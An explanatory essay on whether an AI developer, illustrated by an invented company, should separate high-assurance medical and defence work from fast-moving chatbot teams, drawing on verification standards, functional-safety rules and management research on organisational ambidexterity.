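# Separating high-assurance AI work from fast-moving product teams

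## What is being separated, and from what

AI companies tend to build one general system and sell it for many uses, which differ widely in how much proof of safety they need. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe can tolerate an odd answer, but a weapon, a medical device or a driverless car has to work safely the first time, so the people responsible for it want strong evidence before anyone switches it on. AI developers therefore have to ask whether one company can do both kinds of work, and whether the same teams should do them. Aircraft makers, banks and navies faced versions of this organisational design question long before.

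Penhallow, an invented company, has trained one large AI model, its base model, from which it builds everything it sells. The public uses the model as a chatbot. Hospitals buy it as a dosing aid that proposes a dose after a clinician enters a patient's weight, kidney function and current medicines. A defence ministry buys it as an analysis tool that reads sensor logs and intercepted messages and flags vehicles or buildings for a human analyst to look at. The same few hundred engineers work on all three products, and their bonuses depend on the company's total sales.

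### One model, three products

The chatbot team can release a new version on Tuesday, read the complaints and ship a fix on Thursday. This is mostly a sensible way to work on a chatbot, because most faults do little harm and users report them quickly.

The dosing aid is different because, in the United States, software that sets doses may need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices. *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI* (Pennic, 2026) describes a phone app that received clearance. It uses readings from a glucose monitor to adjust insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes who inject insulin. That app handles one drug for one group of patients, whereas Penhallow's model will answer questions about anything. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Doximity, a clinical AI company, found that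 popular models got doses wrong, sometimes dangerously. But Doximity sells a dose-checking tool that came out ahead in the comparison, so it is hard to say how badly general models do at dosing.

Medical evidence is not always strong either. Shroff (2026) reports in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* that, of 1,357 AI-enabled devices the FDA had authorised, only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had been tested on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. For generative AI, the kind Penhallow sells, the FDA was still asking for comments on possible rules in August 2026 (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). Penhallow could therefore satisfy the regulator without having shown that its product is good for patients. Its own people would have to decide how much more evidence to gather, which is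 one reason the company's internal organisation matters.

The evidence for the ministry's tool has to fit a stated use. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US defence department's ethical principles for AI, defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, "while operating within its defined scope", will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risk. Penhallow's engineers can list the situations in which ministry analysts will use the tool, but nobody can do this for the chatbot.

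The products also differ in who gets hurt. A chatbot user usually chose the product, sees the answer and can ignore it. A patient did not choose the dosing software and may never learn that it helped set the dose. The people inside a building that the ministry's tool wrongly flagged are not customers and have no built-in way to complain. A company can fix faults after launch only if it hears about them, and with the other two products it may not.

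The two kinds of work also differ in pace. In *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university text on industrial safety systems, Lundteigen cites a suggestion from the certification firm Exida that a device needs 30 million operating hours, across at least ten applications, before engineers rely on its record in the field. With 1,000 units in service, that takes about 3.4 years, and a software upgrade can invalidate the data. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that developers of the most capable AI models update them continuously between major releases. The chatbot team might ship several improvements in a good month, and each one may invalidate the dosing team's evidence.

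High-assurance work requires strong evidence that a system will not fail dangerously before people may use it. Product culture rewards frequent release, user growth and fixing faults after launch. Penhallow's hospital and defence products call for high-assurance work because of how they are used, even though they run on the same model as its chatbot, which was developed in a product culture. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly argues that, "in some deployment contexts", the most advanced AI systems fit the basic definition of a safety-critical system, which is one whose failure could kill people or cause serious damage.

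The extent of the conflict in pace is debatable. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) acknowledge that people see traditional assurance as an obstacle to innovation, often costly and slow. They propose making it more rigorous and developing it incrementally alongside the design. If that works for AI, part of the reason for separating the two kinds of work disappears.

### Degrees of separation

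Telecommunications regulators have had to consider carefully how far to separate the parts of a company. A former monopoly often owns the network that its rivals must also use, and regulators want to stop the network arm from favouring the retail arm. Cave's *Six Degrees of Separation* listed variants of a remedy that stops short of breaking the company up. The network operator FiberCop describes the scale that came out of this work. Its middle steps start with a separate business that has its own offices, brand and information systems. Next come incentives for senior managers tied to that business, then a divisional board with directors independent of the group, then a separate legal entity, and finally a different owner. Legal separation still leaves one owner collecting the profits from both arms.

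Penhallow could separate any of these:

- its people, so that dosing engineers never rotate onto the chatbot;
- its managers, so that the head of medical products does not report to the head of consumer products;
- its budget, so that the chatbot team cannot raid the dosing team's money before a launch;
- its pay, so that a dosing engineer's bonus does not rise with chatbot subscriptions;
- its code, so that the hospital software changes on its own schedule;
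- its data, so that patient records and classified material stay out of consumer systems;
- its legal entity, so that a subsidiary with its own directors holds the hospital contracts.

Separating one item does not separate the others. A medical subsidiary could have its own directors and still pay its staff in the parent's shares. A dosing team could have a protected budget and its own bonus scheme but sit two desks away from the chatbot team. Code is probably the hardest to separate, since every product reuses one base model.

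### Whom the checkers answer to

Engineers have precise definitions for one part of this, the independence of the people who check a product. They call the checking verification and validation: finding out whether software meets its requirements and serves its intended use. In its standard on the subject, IEEE 1012, the engineers' professional body IEEE (2005) defines independence by three parameters. (The current edition, IEEE (2025), covers whole systems and hardware as well as software.)

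Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. They use their own test tools, or test any shared tools for errors that could hide faults in the product. Managerial independence means that the checkers work in an organisation separate from the developers and the programme's managers. They choose what to examine, how and when, and they report their findings without asking the developers' permission. Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the checking budget, so that nobody can divert it when the project runs late.

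IEEE describes five common arrangements, which keep more or less of each.

| Form | Who checks | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation, typically another company | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
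| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the product | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, who mainly check that the builders follow procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Where an error could kill people, regulations and standards generally require the classical form. A company like Penhallow would more naturally end up with the internal form, which has the advantage that the checkers already know the system. But they may also share the assumptions that kept the developers from seeing an error. Their colleagues can pressure them to test less aggressively, and the development group controls the money. According to a National Academies Press volume, large changes and critical deadlines are reasons to check more, whatever the cost, but tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to check less.

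### More danger, more distance

Another standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, makes the checker's required independence depend on the danger. It applies to electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as shutting down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. Each function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. In Lundteigen's worked example, a SIL 2 function may fail on no more than one demand in a hundred.

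Someone must then assess whether the system is safe enough, and that assessor must be more independent of the builders at higher safety levels. The final draft of the first edition (IEC, 1997) sets the minimum independence by safety level for building the system, and by the consequence of a failure for most other stages of its life.

| Required safety level | Consequence of failure | Minimum independence of the assessor |
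|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Minor injury | A person |
| SIL 2 | Serious permanent injury, or one death | A person, or a department if the design is new or complex |
| SIL 3 | Several deaths | A department, or an organisation if the design is new or complex |
| SIL 4 | Very many deaths | An organisation |

The companion volume of definitions, also IEC (1997), defines these terms precisely. An independent person is separate from the activities being assessed and has no direct responsibility for them. An independent department is separate from the departments that carry out those activities. An independent organisation is separate "by management and other resources". The 1997 draft allowed a company to use a lower level of independence if it documented its reasons. The table in the 2010 edition, which the equipment maker Yokogawa reproduces in *Functional Safety Assessments*, marks anything below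 the minimum as insufficient.

The ladder exists because people find it hard to see faults in their own work. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) calls this self-confirmation bias and says that protection against it has to grow with the risk. Intertek sells independent assessments, so it has an interest in making this argument, but its account of what goes wrong is believable: companies discover the gap in independence late in a project, when the assessors already sit inside the delivery team and the reporting lines are fixed.

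Penhallow's dosing aid would rank high on this scale. One wrong dose can kill a patient, and the same fault in every hospital that runs the software could kill several, which calls for at least an independent department. The 1997 draft then lists the factors that should move a company to the stricter option: little experience with similar designs, complexity, novelty of design or technology, and a lack of standardisation. Nearly all of these apply to a large AI model, so the dosing aid would call for an independent organisation.

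This is an analogy, since medicine and defence have their own rules and IEC 61508 does not fit AI well. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects a third edition of the standard in early 2027. Voting closed on 13 November 2026, and the changes include new requirements on levels of independence (IEC, 2026). The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* sorts AI software into three classes. The standard would apply to class I, and to class II with additional requirements. For class III, which established safety methods cannot assure, the draft extends safety levels only to the hardware that runs the software. A large general model probably belongs in class III.

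### Separating the work and separating the approval

Both standards separate checking a product from building it, but neither requires the builders of dangerous products to work apart from the builders of harmless ones. People who argue about "separation" in AI companies could mean either. Penhallow could move its dosing engineers into a subsidiary that approves its own releases, which would separate the work but leave approval with the builders. It could instead leave the engineers where they are and give a medical safety board the power to refuse a release. It could also move the engineers and give the board that power.

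Separating the approval is usually cheaper than separating the engineering. Lundteigen writes that an independent assessment of an industrial safety system relies on spot checks and takes one or two people a few days to prepare and a day or two on site. Assessing an AI model would surely take more work than that, but still far less than running a second engineering department.

The approver's influence depends on when it gets involved. Feakins and colleagues object to safety arguments for AI that rest on tests of a finished model. They write that aerospace systems are safe to deploy because of engineering decisions throughout development, and that testing is one step among many. A board that sees only the finished dosing aid can reject it but cannot change how the engineers trained it. IEC 61508 addresses this by having assessors follow the system throughout its life, with access to everyone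 involved.

Even so, the assessor under the 1997 draft only recommends acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection, and IEEE's checkers only report what they find. An independent approver, by contrast, is a body that can stop a product's release and neither builds the product nor answers to those who build it. Outside assessors of AI developers often lack even the basic freedoms in IEEE's definition. Developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

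These definitions limit managers' influence over checkers better than they limit financial interests. IEEE defines financial independence by who controls the checking budget, so a checker can meet the definition and still own Penhallow shares. Under a note in the 1997 draft of IEC 61508, a company's own unit can count as an independent organisation if its management and resources are separate. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes the same gap in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The review objects that the safety case listed economic incentives to reduce oversight as a threat to its conclusion but included no organisational commitments to counter them.

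People give four answers to Penhallow's problem. Advocates of a separate unit would give high-assurance work its own staff, managers and processes, joined to the rest of the company only at the top. Management scholars call this structural ambidexterity. Advocates of embedded assurance would make the people who build each product responsible for its safety, because they make the decisions that safety depends on. Advocates of an independent approver would let the teams stay mixed and give a body outside them the power to stop a release. Sceptics of all three hold that shared incentives determine the outcome whatever the structure. These incentives are pay, shares, promotion and budgets that depend on the success of the company or of the product under review.

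## The case for a separate unit

Supporters of a separate unit argue that products that must not fail need different working habits from products that must win users. They also argue that when both kinds of work share managers and targets, people and money gradually move from the slower kind to the faster kind, and that a boundary between them stops this. Management scholars have studied these claims for decades, though mostly in companies that wanted to launch something new and seldom in companies that had to keep something safe.

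### Why the habits conflict

Much of that research goes back to March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). March, an organisation theorist at Stanford, divided what companies do into exploration and exploitation. Exploration is the search for new possibilities, which involves experiments and wasted effort. Exploitation is refining and using what the company already does well. Companies need both, and both draw on the same people and money.

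The paper includes a model of competition in which each company's performance is a random draw from a bell curve. A company with ten identical rivals has a one-in-eleven chance, about 9%, of finishing first, and the same chance of finishing last. If it standardises its work so that the spread of its performance (the standard deviation) halves while the average stays the same, both chances drop to about 2%. With only one rival, the spread makes no difference to these chances, but it matters more as the number of rivals grows.

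Penhallow's chatbot has many rivals, and users drift towards the best one. The chatbot team can release several features that fail for each one that users love, because it can withdraw the failures. A hospital gains little from a dosing aid's occasional brilliant answers and cares a great deal about its worst ones. The habits that make the dosing aid safer could therefore make the chatbot less likely to beat its rivals.

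In March's model, though, greater reliability reduces a company's chance of winning only if it removes the best results along with the worst. Requiring a month of review for every change to the AI model certainly limits how good the chatbot can get, but a test that catches dangerous doses probably doesn't.

### How fast work crowds out slow work

March worried about exploration because its rewards are less certain than those of exploitation, arrive later and often appear in another part of the organisation. A company that learns from experience learns faster from activities that give quick, clear results. It then gets better at those activities, which improves the results and gives it a reason to do more of them.

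Suppose Penhallow's managers review both teams every quarter. The chatbot team reports a dozen releases and a rise in subscriptions, and the managers can see which releases caused the rise. The dosing team reports that its hospital study is on schedule, with results expected in two years. The managers move five engineers to the chatbot, which is a reasonable decision given these reports. Next quarter the chatbot's numbers are even better, and the dosing team, with five fewer engineers, now expects results in two and a half years.

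Nobody decided to neglect the dosing aid. March observes that companies make many of these choices implicitly, through the way they set targets and reward people. Safety work is at a further disadvantage because success means that nothing goes wrong, so an engineer who removes a fault before release has no visible result to show for it.

Managers who understand all this could correct for it without moving anyone, by giving the dosing team its own targets and promising not to cut its budget. People who want a separate unit doubt that managers would keep that promise for years, especially in the month before a big chatbot launch.

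### What a boundary might do

March also ran a simulation that gives a reason for keeping some people different from their colleagues. The simulation has 50 people and an organisational "code", the procedures and accepted beliefs that they share. Reality consists of 30 facts, each either +1 or −1. For each fact, a person or the code can have the right value, the wrong value or none.

In every period, people who disagree with the code adopt its view with a fixed probability, which represents how quickly newcomers absorb the company's ways. The code meanwhile shifts towards the majority view of the people whose beliefs are more accurate than the code. Eventually everyone agrees and learning stops, whether or not the shared beliefs are true.

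March ran each version of the model 80 times. Organisations whose members absorbed the code slowly ended up with more knowledge, because the code can be updated only from members whose beliefs still differ from it. The best results came from combining slow-learning members with a code that updated quickly. A mix of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. During the learning process, the slow learners contributed a disproportionate share of the new knowledge, while the fast learners got more of the benefit. Individuals therefore have little reason to volunteer to be slow.

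Dosing engineers who sit among chatbot engineers will presumably pick up their habits and then have less to teach anyone. Putting the dosing engineers in a separate unit would slow this down. But in March's simulation, companies also do better when they learn quickly from their dissenters, and a separate unit could slow that learning too. March did not model separate units, so the simulation supports keeping people different but doesn't show that a separate unit is the best way to do it.

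### The 35 attempts

In *The Ambidextrous Organization*, O'Reilly and Tushman (2004) compared the organizational structures used in 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries, and sorted them into four designs.

| Design | Where the project sat | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Inside the ordinary departments | 7 | 25% |
| Cross-functional team | Inside the organisation but outside its usual hierarchy | 9 | None |
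| Unsupported team | Outside both the organisation and its hierarchy | 4 | None |
| Ambidextrous | In a separate unit whose leaders belonged to the senior management hierarchy | 15 | More than 90% |

Advocates of a separate unit recommend the ambidextrous design, also known as structural ambidexterity. It also seemed good for the old business, which held steady or improved in almost every ambidextrous case and often declined under the other designs. Functional designs did just as well only when the new product was meant to replace an existing one directly.

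The projects that changed design partway through are more persuasive evidence than the headline figures because each can be compared with its own earlier performance. Eight moved to the ambidextrous design, and seven of them improved substantially. Three moved away from it, and two of them got substantially worse.

The online edition of *USA Today* was one project that switched. In 1995 the newspaper's publisher, Tom Curley, put an executive in charge of an independent online unit on a different floor, staffed with people from outside the paper. The unit made a small profit but grew slowly. Other executives saw it as a competitor and withheld resources from it, the newspaper used most of the available capital, and good staff began to leave.

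The head of the unit wanted a complete spin-off, but Curley decided the unit was already too isolated. From 2000 he kept it physically separate, with its own staffing and culture, but had its new head meet the newspaper's editor every day to share stories. He also replaced executive bonuses tied to each unit's own goals with a common bonus, and dismissed 40% of his executive team.

The contact-lens maker Ciba Vision did something similar in the 1990s. Its new units had their own research, finance and marketing staff and chose their own reward systems, but their leaders all reported to one vice president who knew the old business well. Ciba Vision, too, paid managers mainly for the performance of the whole company.

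These results are weaker than they look in the table. O'Reilly and Tushman judged success themselves, and they counted a project as successful if it made money or if the company applied "practical market or technical learning" from it. The second test is easy to apply generously. The 25% is also odd, since no whole number of projects out of seven gives that figure. Up to eleven projects changed design, and they do not explain which design they counted these projects under.

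Cause and effect could also run the other way, since executives may give a separate unit and a place in senior management to projects they already believe in. Those projects would get more money and patience under any structure. Tushman also has a commercial interest in the subject, because he directs a consulting firm that specialises in innovation. *Organizational designs and innovation streams*, a later academic paper from the same research group, followed 13 business units and 22 innovations over time and again found that ambidextrous designs did better. This supports the earlier finding, but the shared research group means it is not really an independent replication.

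### Separation needs links

Curley's experience suggests that a separate unit can be too separate. Jansen, Tempelaar and colleagues tested this on a larger group of companies in *Structural Differentiation and Ambidexterity* (2009). They surveyed the executive directors of 4,000 private firms with at least 25 employees, and 452 replied. A year later they asked the same directors about their firms' innovation, and 230 gave usable answers.

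The directors rated statements on a seven-point scale. Six statements measured separation, for example whether innovation and production were "structurally separated". Eight measured whether the firm produced radical innovations for new markets and small improvements for existing customers. The researchers added the scores for the two kinds of innovation to measure ambidexterity.

More separated firms scored higher. After allowing for size, age, industry and a few other things, a firm one standard deviation above average on separation scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on ambidexterity. The researchers then added four kinds of link between units to the calculation:

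- senior managers who get on well and support each other (0.15);
- formal connections lower down, such as mixed teams and job rotation (0.15);
- informal contact between staff in different departments (0.17);
- senior managers' pay that depends on the whole firm's results (0.06, which is not statistically significant).

With these included, the figure for separation itself fell to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant. Jansen and colleagues conclude that separation works indirectly, through a cohesive senior team and formal connections lower in the organization. Informal contact helped too, but separated firms did not have significantly more of it.

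These results don't establish that separation works only through links. Nearly half of the original association remains, and a sample of 230 firms is too small to tell the remaining 0.11 from zero. The survey also measured separation and links at the same time, so firms with good links may simply find it easier to separate. In addition, the same director usually supplied every score for a firm, including its innovation score.

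The survey's definition of a link is an awkward fit for Penhallow. One of its statements about formal connections was that employees regularly rotate between jobs. Rotation spreads knowledge in a company that makes contact lenses, but at Penhallow it would send chatbot engineers into the dosing team every year, along with the habits that the boundary was supposed to keep out. Penhallow would want links that pass on information about faults in the base model but not deadlines, and the survey did not distinguish between links that pass on one and links that pass on the other.

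### What the pooled studies add

Companies might manage both kinds of work well and still gain little from it. In *Organizational ambidexterity and performance*, Junni and colleagues (2013) pooled earlier studies to see whether ambidextrous firms perform better. The answer depended heavily on the setting and the measures used. For instance, the link between ambidexterity and performance was stronger outside manufacturing and in studies that used people's perceptions of performance.

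*Learning organizational ambidexterity* (2019) gives the corrected overall correlation from that meta-analysis as 0.06. If that is right, ambidexterity accounts for less than half of one per cent of the variation in performance between firms. Marin Idarraga and Sabidussi pooled 330 studies in *Ambidexterity and innovation* and also dispute the assumption that ambidexterity directly improves performance.

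This weakens the case for ambidexterity as a route to profit, but it matters less for Penhallow. The studies test whether doing both kinds of work is profitable, and Penhallow has already signed contracts for both. It needs to know whether a boundary between them helps it do both properly.

*Structural and Contextual Approaches to Ambidexterity* (Fourne, Rosenbusch and colleagues, 2019) addresses that question more directly. It combines 114 studies covering 33,492 organisations and compares separate units with contextual ambidexterity, in which the same people divide their time between the two kinds of work. Separate units helped firms of all sizes balance exploration and exploitation, and helped more in high-technology settings. Service firms did better without them. Penhallow is a high-technology company that sells a service, so both findings seem to apply to it.

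### Does any of this apply to safety?

The companies in these studies wanted to protect a new, loosely run unit from a careful, established one. Penhallow instead needs to protect its careful unit from the fast one. A quick reading of March suggests that high-assurance work is exploitation, since it is methodical and emphasizes reliability, and that it would therefore crowd out the fast unit's work.

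But in March's explanation, newness matters only because feedback on new things tends to be slow and uncertain. He attributes the advantage of exploitation to the "certainty, speed, proximity, and clarity" of its results. At Penhallow, the chatbot's results have all four qualities, while the dosing aid's have few of them. The argument also applies to money. The website was short of money because the newspaper was the established business and used most of the capital, and if the chatbot earns most of Penhallow's income, the dosing team is in the same position. The crowding-out argument therefore applies quite well to careful work, even though March was writing about exploration.

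Regulation somewhat weakens the argument about crowding out. If the dosing aid needs FDA clearance, clearance is a clear goal with a target date, and a manager who takes away the engineers needed to get it will soon notice the effect. Crowding out should do the most damage to evidence that no regulator requires, such as a long study of whether patients do better.

The evidence for the boundary itself is harder to apply to high-assurance AI work. O'Reilly and Tushman found that established businesses tended to hold up better alongside a separate new unit, which is the closest this research comes to showing that separation protects the careful side. But they measured competitive performance, while Jansen and colleagues measured innovation as executives reported it, and neither group counted accidents. A medical unit that met all its commercial goals could count as a success in both studies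 even if its product occasionally poisoned people. More relevant evidence would come from separate units whose main job is to be careful, such as defence divisions and driverless-car companies like Waymo.

Structural ambidexterity also leaves senior managers to resolve conflicts between the units, so a separate unit does much less to protect its engineers from the person who runs both units than from other teams. Ciba Vision's president cancelled dozens of small research projects on conventional lenses and gave the entire corporate research budget to the new units. That decision worked out well, but the president of Penhallow could just as easily cancel the dosing team's safety studies to pay for a chatbot launch.

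### Skunk Works

O'Reilly and Tushman describe the first version of the *USA Today* website as "a kind of skunk-works operation". The term comes from the Skunk Works, a unit the engineer Kelly Johnson set up inside the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1943. His small team built a prototype jet fighter in 143 days. Johnson's rules for later projects gave the manager almost complete control and a direct line to a senior executive, and kept staff and paperwork to a minimum.

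The unit still depended on Lockheed for engineers, money, and the factories that built the fighter in quantity once the Army wanted more than a prototype. A separate medical unit at Penhallow would depend on its parent even more, since it could not sell anything without the base model.

Johnson used his independence to go faster. One of his rules warned against duplicating inspections, whereas Penhallow's medical unit might want to be separate so that it could inspect things twice. Separation helps preserve whatever habits the unit's leaders bring, so Penhallow would have to choose those leaders for their caution. Moving the dosing engineers to another building would achieve very little if their manager were impatient.

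### A whole company without a product team

Safe Superintelligence is a separate company, which takes it further from product teams than any division can be. Ilya Sutskever left his job as OpenAI's chief scientist in May 2024 and founded the company a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It aims to build a safe superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. The Chinese news report *Ilya新模型要来了* (机器之心, 2026) describes a company with one goal, one product and one roadmap, which does not chase frequent releases or compete for rankings. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) says that Sutskever planned to release no intermediate products and to keep short-term commercial pressure out of the work.

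This removes the crowding-out problem because there is no chatbot team to lose engineers to. Penhallow could not copy it without giving up most of its business. The arrangement also needs patient investors, which the company has found so far. In 2025 it raised money at a valuation of $32 billion with no revenue or product. By August 2026 it had raised a total of $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

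Like the Skunk Works, SSI still needs things it cannot make for itself. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that the chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake in SSI in July 2026, and that SSI expects the deal to give it ten times as much computing power within 12 months. 余 puts the investment at $5 billion and adds that Nvidia had rare access to SSI's secret research. As both a large shareholder and the supplier of SSI's computers, Nvidia could exert a good deal of pressure if it became impatient.

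There were signs in August 2026 that the quiet period was ending. The investor Gavin Baker had said on a podcast that Safe Superintelligence planned to release its first model that month. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which backs the company, announced that he had just received access to the year's most important new model. He did not name the developer, but 机器之心 reported that clues pointed to Safe Superintelligence.

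By then the company had gone two years without publishing research, so outsiders could not judge whether its separation from product work had produced safer AI. It had at least shown that a developer can raise billions of dollars without a product team. It plans to advance capability and safety together. This approach separates the work from product culture, but it seems to leave the people who build the system responsible for its safety.

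## The case for building assurance into product teams

Advocates of embedded assurance think Penhallow should leave safety to the people who build its AI, as Safe Superintelligence does, even though Penhallow has products to ship. OpenAI moved in this direction when it merged its safety and research teams. Embedded assurance ranks low on IEEE's scale because the checkers have almost no independence. Its supporters think independent checkers lose more in knowledge than they gain in objectivity.

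### What a distant unit misses

Supporters of embedding argue that inspection can't make a product safe, because engineers make many of the decisions that determine its safety long before anyone tests it. The dosing aid's engineers choose which hospital records to train on, whether the screen shows one dose or a range, and whether the software gives a dose when a kidney result is missing. A tester may later find that the finished product overdoses people with weak kidneys. By then, the fix could take months of retraining. With hospitals expecting delivery in three weeks, Penhallow might well settle for a warning on the screen. An engineer who had worried about kidneys in the first month could have prevented the problem easily.

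A separate unit also hears about decisions late. Suppose the chatbot team retrains the base model to give shorter answers because users like them. The team has no reason to see this as a medical decision, so it doesn't tell the medical safety unit. Weeks later, the unit discovers that the dosing aid has stopped mentioning drug interactions. A safety engineer who sat with the chatbot team would have heard about the plan before the retraining began.

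Having a separate safety unit may also change how everyone else behaves. An engineer who notices the model confusing two drug names may assume the unit already knows. If the unit mostly gets involved at the end of projects and delays them, teams will learn to tell it as little as possible. An objection to making product teams responsible for assurance is that when everyone shares the work, it can go undone, particularly when it competes with a release date.

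### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The systems engineer Nancy Leveson gives the argument a firmer basis. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply her work and other research on disasters to AI. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for a model's performance.)

An engineer who follows Leveson first lists the losses to avoid, such as a patient's death, and identifies the hazards, which are system states that can lead to those losses. The engineer then redesigns the system so that a hazard cannot arise or, failing that, adds controls that return the system to normal. The system includes the managers, the schedule and the bonuses as well as the software.

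In this approach, an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification. Suppose a hospital's scales show pounds but Penhallow's software expects kilograms. A nurse enters 154 for a patient who weighs 70 kilograms. For a drug dosed by weight, the model then correctly calculates the dose for someone who weighs 154 kilograms, which is more than twice what the patient needs. Testing the model more thoroughly would not prevent this error, because the model's calculation was correct.

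Kroll and colleagues describe a case from American health care. Developers built a model to find patients who needed extra care, and used the cost of each patient's past care to measure how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on health care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers were explicitly worried about bias. To catch this, an inspector would have had to question the choice of measure, which the developers made early on.

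All this supports designing safety in from the start, but it gives less support to leaving safety to the builders. The hazard with the scales comes from how the work of the hospital, the screen's designers and the model's trainers fits together. Each group could reasonably think that its own part was fine, so somebody has to look at the whole. Kroll and colleagues criticise current approaches to AI safety for pushing responsibility down to front-line developers and users. They favour senior safety roles, and they list safety reviews without veto power among the symptoms of bad incentives.

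### Organisations that rarely fail

Researchers have also studied high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, which run dangerous technology with very few accidents. According to Kroll and colleagues' summary of this research, people in these organisations investigate small irregularities instead of getting used to them, and value maintenance as well as innovation. After a failure, they try to improve the system before looking for someone to blame. Their duties partly overlap so that they can check each other's work. Responsibility for safety is widely shared, but everyone knows who makes each decision, which partly answers the worry that no one will own the job.

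It is hard to know how much these habits explain, because researchers tended to pick organisations with good records and describe what they did. A company that copies those practices may not get the same record. Kroll and colleagues themselves warn against treating a safety culture as something managers can install.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 complicates the case for embedding. A few engineers repeatedly warned that launching in such cold weather made the rockets more likely to fail, but pressures at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from prevailing. The people close to the work understood the danger but lacked the power to stop the launch. Appointing an official critic would not easily solve this problem, since experiments have found that a devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues see the dissent as a formality.

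Technology companies already have something like a high-reliability culture for keeping their services running, called site reliability engineering. Its main tool is the error budget. If a service should be available 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the team has used up those minutes, it delays new features. Executives can often overrule the delay, but the culture deliberately makes doing so difficult and requires a written inquiry afterwards. Kroll and colleagues argue that error budgets work because leaders commit to reliability in advance, before there is a launch to argue about.

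Penhallow could borrow the idea of settling the rules early, but a budget of acceptable failures suits downtime better than overdoses. An outage is obvious within minutes and costs the company money, whereas a wrong dose can look like the patient's illness getting worse, and the patient suffers most of the harm. Kroll and colleagues accept this limit. They think that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the commitment has to come from outside, for example through regulation.

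### The same people doing both jobs

Management scholars have tested a related idea, contextual ambidexterity, again without measuring safety. Under this approach, employees choose how to split their time, and managers try to create conditions in which they will choose well. Birkinshaw and Gibson presented their research to managers in *Building Ambidexterity Into an Organization*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. The article describes an operations manager at a coffee and tea distributor in France who ran his plant four days a week and spent the fifth developing a device that reported faults in vending machines.

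The academic version of this argument is Gibson and Birkinshaw's *The Antecedents, Consequences, and Mediating Role of Organizational Ambidexterity* (2004), which draws on data from 4,195 people in 41 business units. Their earlier *Contextual Determinants of Organizational Ambidexterity* (2002) describes the methods in detail and uses almost the same sample, from ten multinational companies.

Managers rated their unit's alignment, for example whether its management systems gave people conflicting objectives. They also rated its adaptability, such as whether it could respond quickly to market changes, and its performance, such as whether it was achieving its full potential. More junior staff described how demanding and how supportive their workplace was. The researchers then sorted the units into four groups and compared their average performance on a seven-point scale.

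| Group | Units | Performance when managers rated everything | Performance when junior staff rated alignment and adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned only | 7 | 3.21 | 3.41 |
| Adaptive only | 11 | 3.74 | 3.88 |
| Moderately ambidextrous | 18 | 4.10 | 4.11 |
| Highly ambidextrous | 5 | 4.60 | 4.13 |

The second set of figures is a check on the first, because managers who are happy with their unit may rate everything about it highly. The groups stayed in the same order, but the highly ambidextrous units' lead over the moderately ambidextrous ones almost vanished. The performance ratings do seem to reflect actual performance, since they correlated strongly (0.75) with companies' financial results relative to their competitors. But Gibson and Birkinshaw measured everything at about the same time, and *Organizational ambidexterity and performance* found stronger effects in studies that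 did this.

The workplace ratings partly supported the theory. Units in the aligned-only group had less demanding and less supportive workplaces than the rest. Most of these units belonged to one company, but the result held when the researchers added units from other companies to the group.

One of the five top units was a consulting business at an American software company, where a manager said that the pace made formal processes impossible and that "a lot of people are making unilateral decisions". This should worry anyone who wants to apply the approach to medicine, though it may suit a consultancy. Gibson and Birkinshaw also concede that when one unit does both kinds of work, alignment typically drives out adaptation. They still prefer combining the work to separating it because this helps the entire organisation to adapt.

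Their research also suggests that Penhallow's executives should not trust their own impression of how well they had embedded safety. In the lower-performing companies, front-line employees rated their working conditions about 1.5 points lower than top managers did. In the better-performing companies, the gap was typically half a point or less. A chief executive could therefore believe that everyone treated safety as part of their job when the engineers thought their job was to ship products.

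Birkinshaw and Gibson recommend separate units as a temporary way to give a new project room to grow before it rejoins the main business. This makes sense for something like a newspaper's first website, but the dosing aid will need careful work for as long as hospitals use it.

Fourne and colleagues found that separate units help, except in service firms. This may be because the same service employee has to handle routine and new requests in a single conversation with a customer. If so, the exception applies more to Penhallow's support staff than to its software engineers. The underlying studies date from 1991 to 2017 and differ in many ways besides structure, so they can't establish whether separate units would help an AI company.

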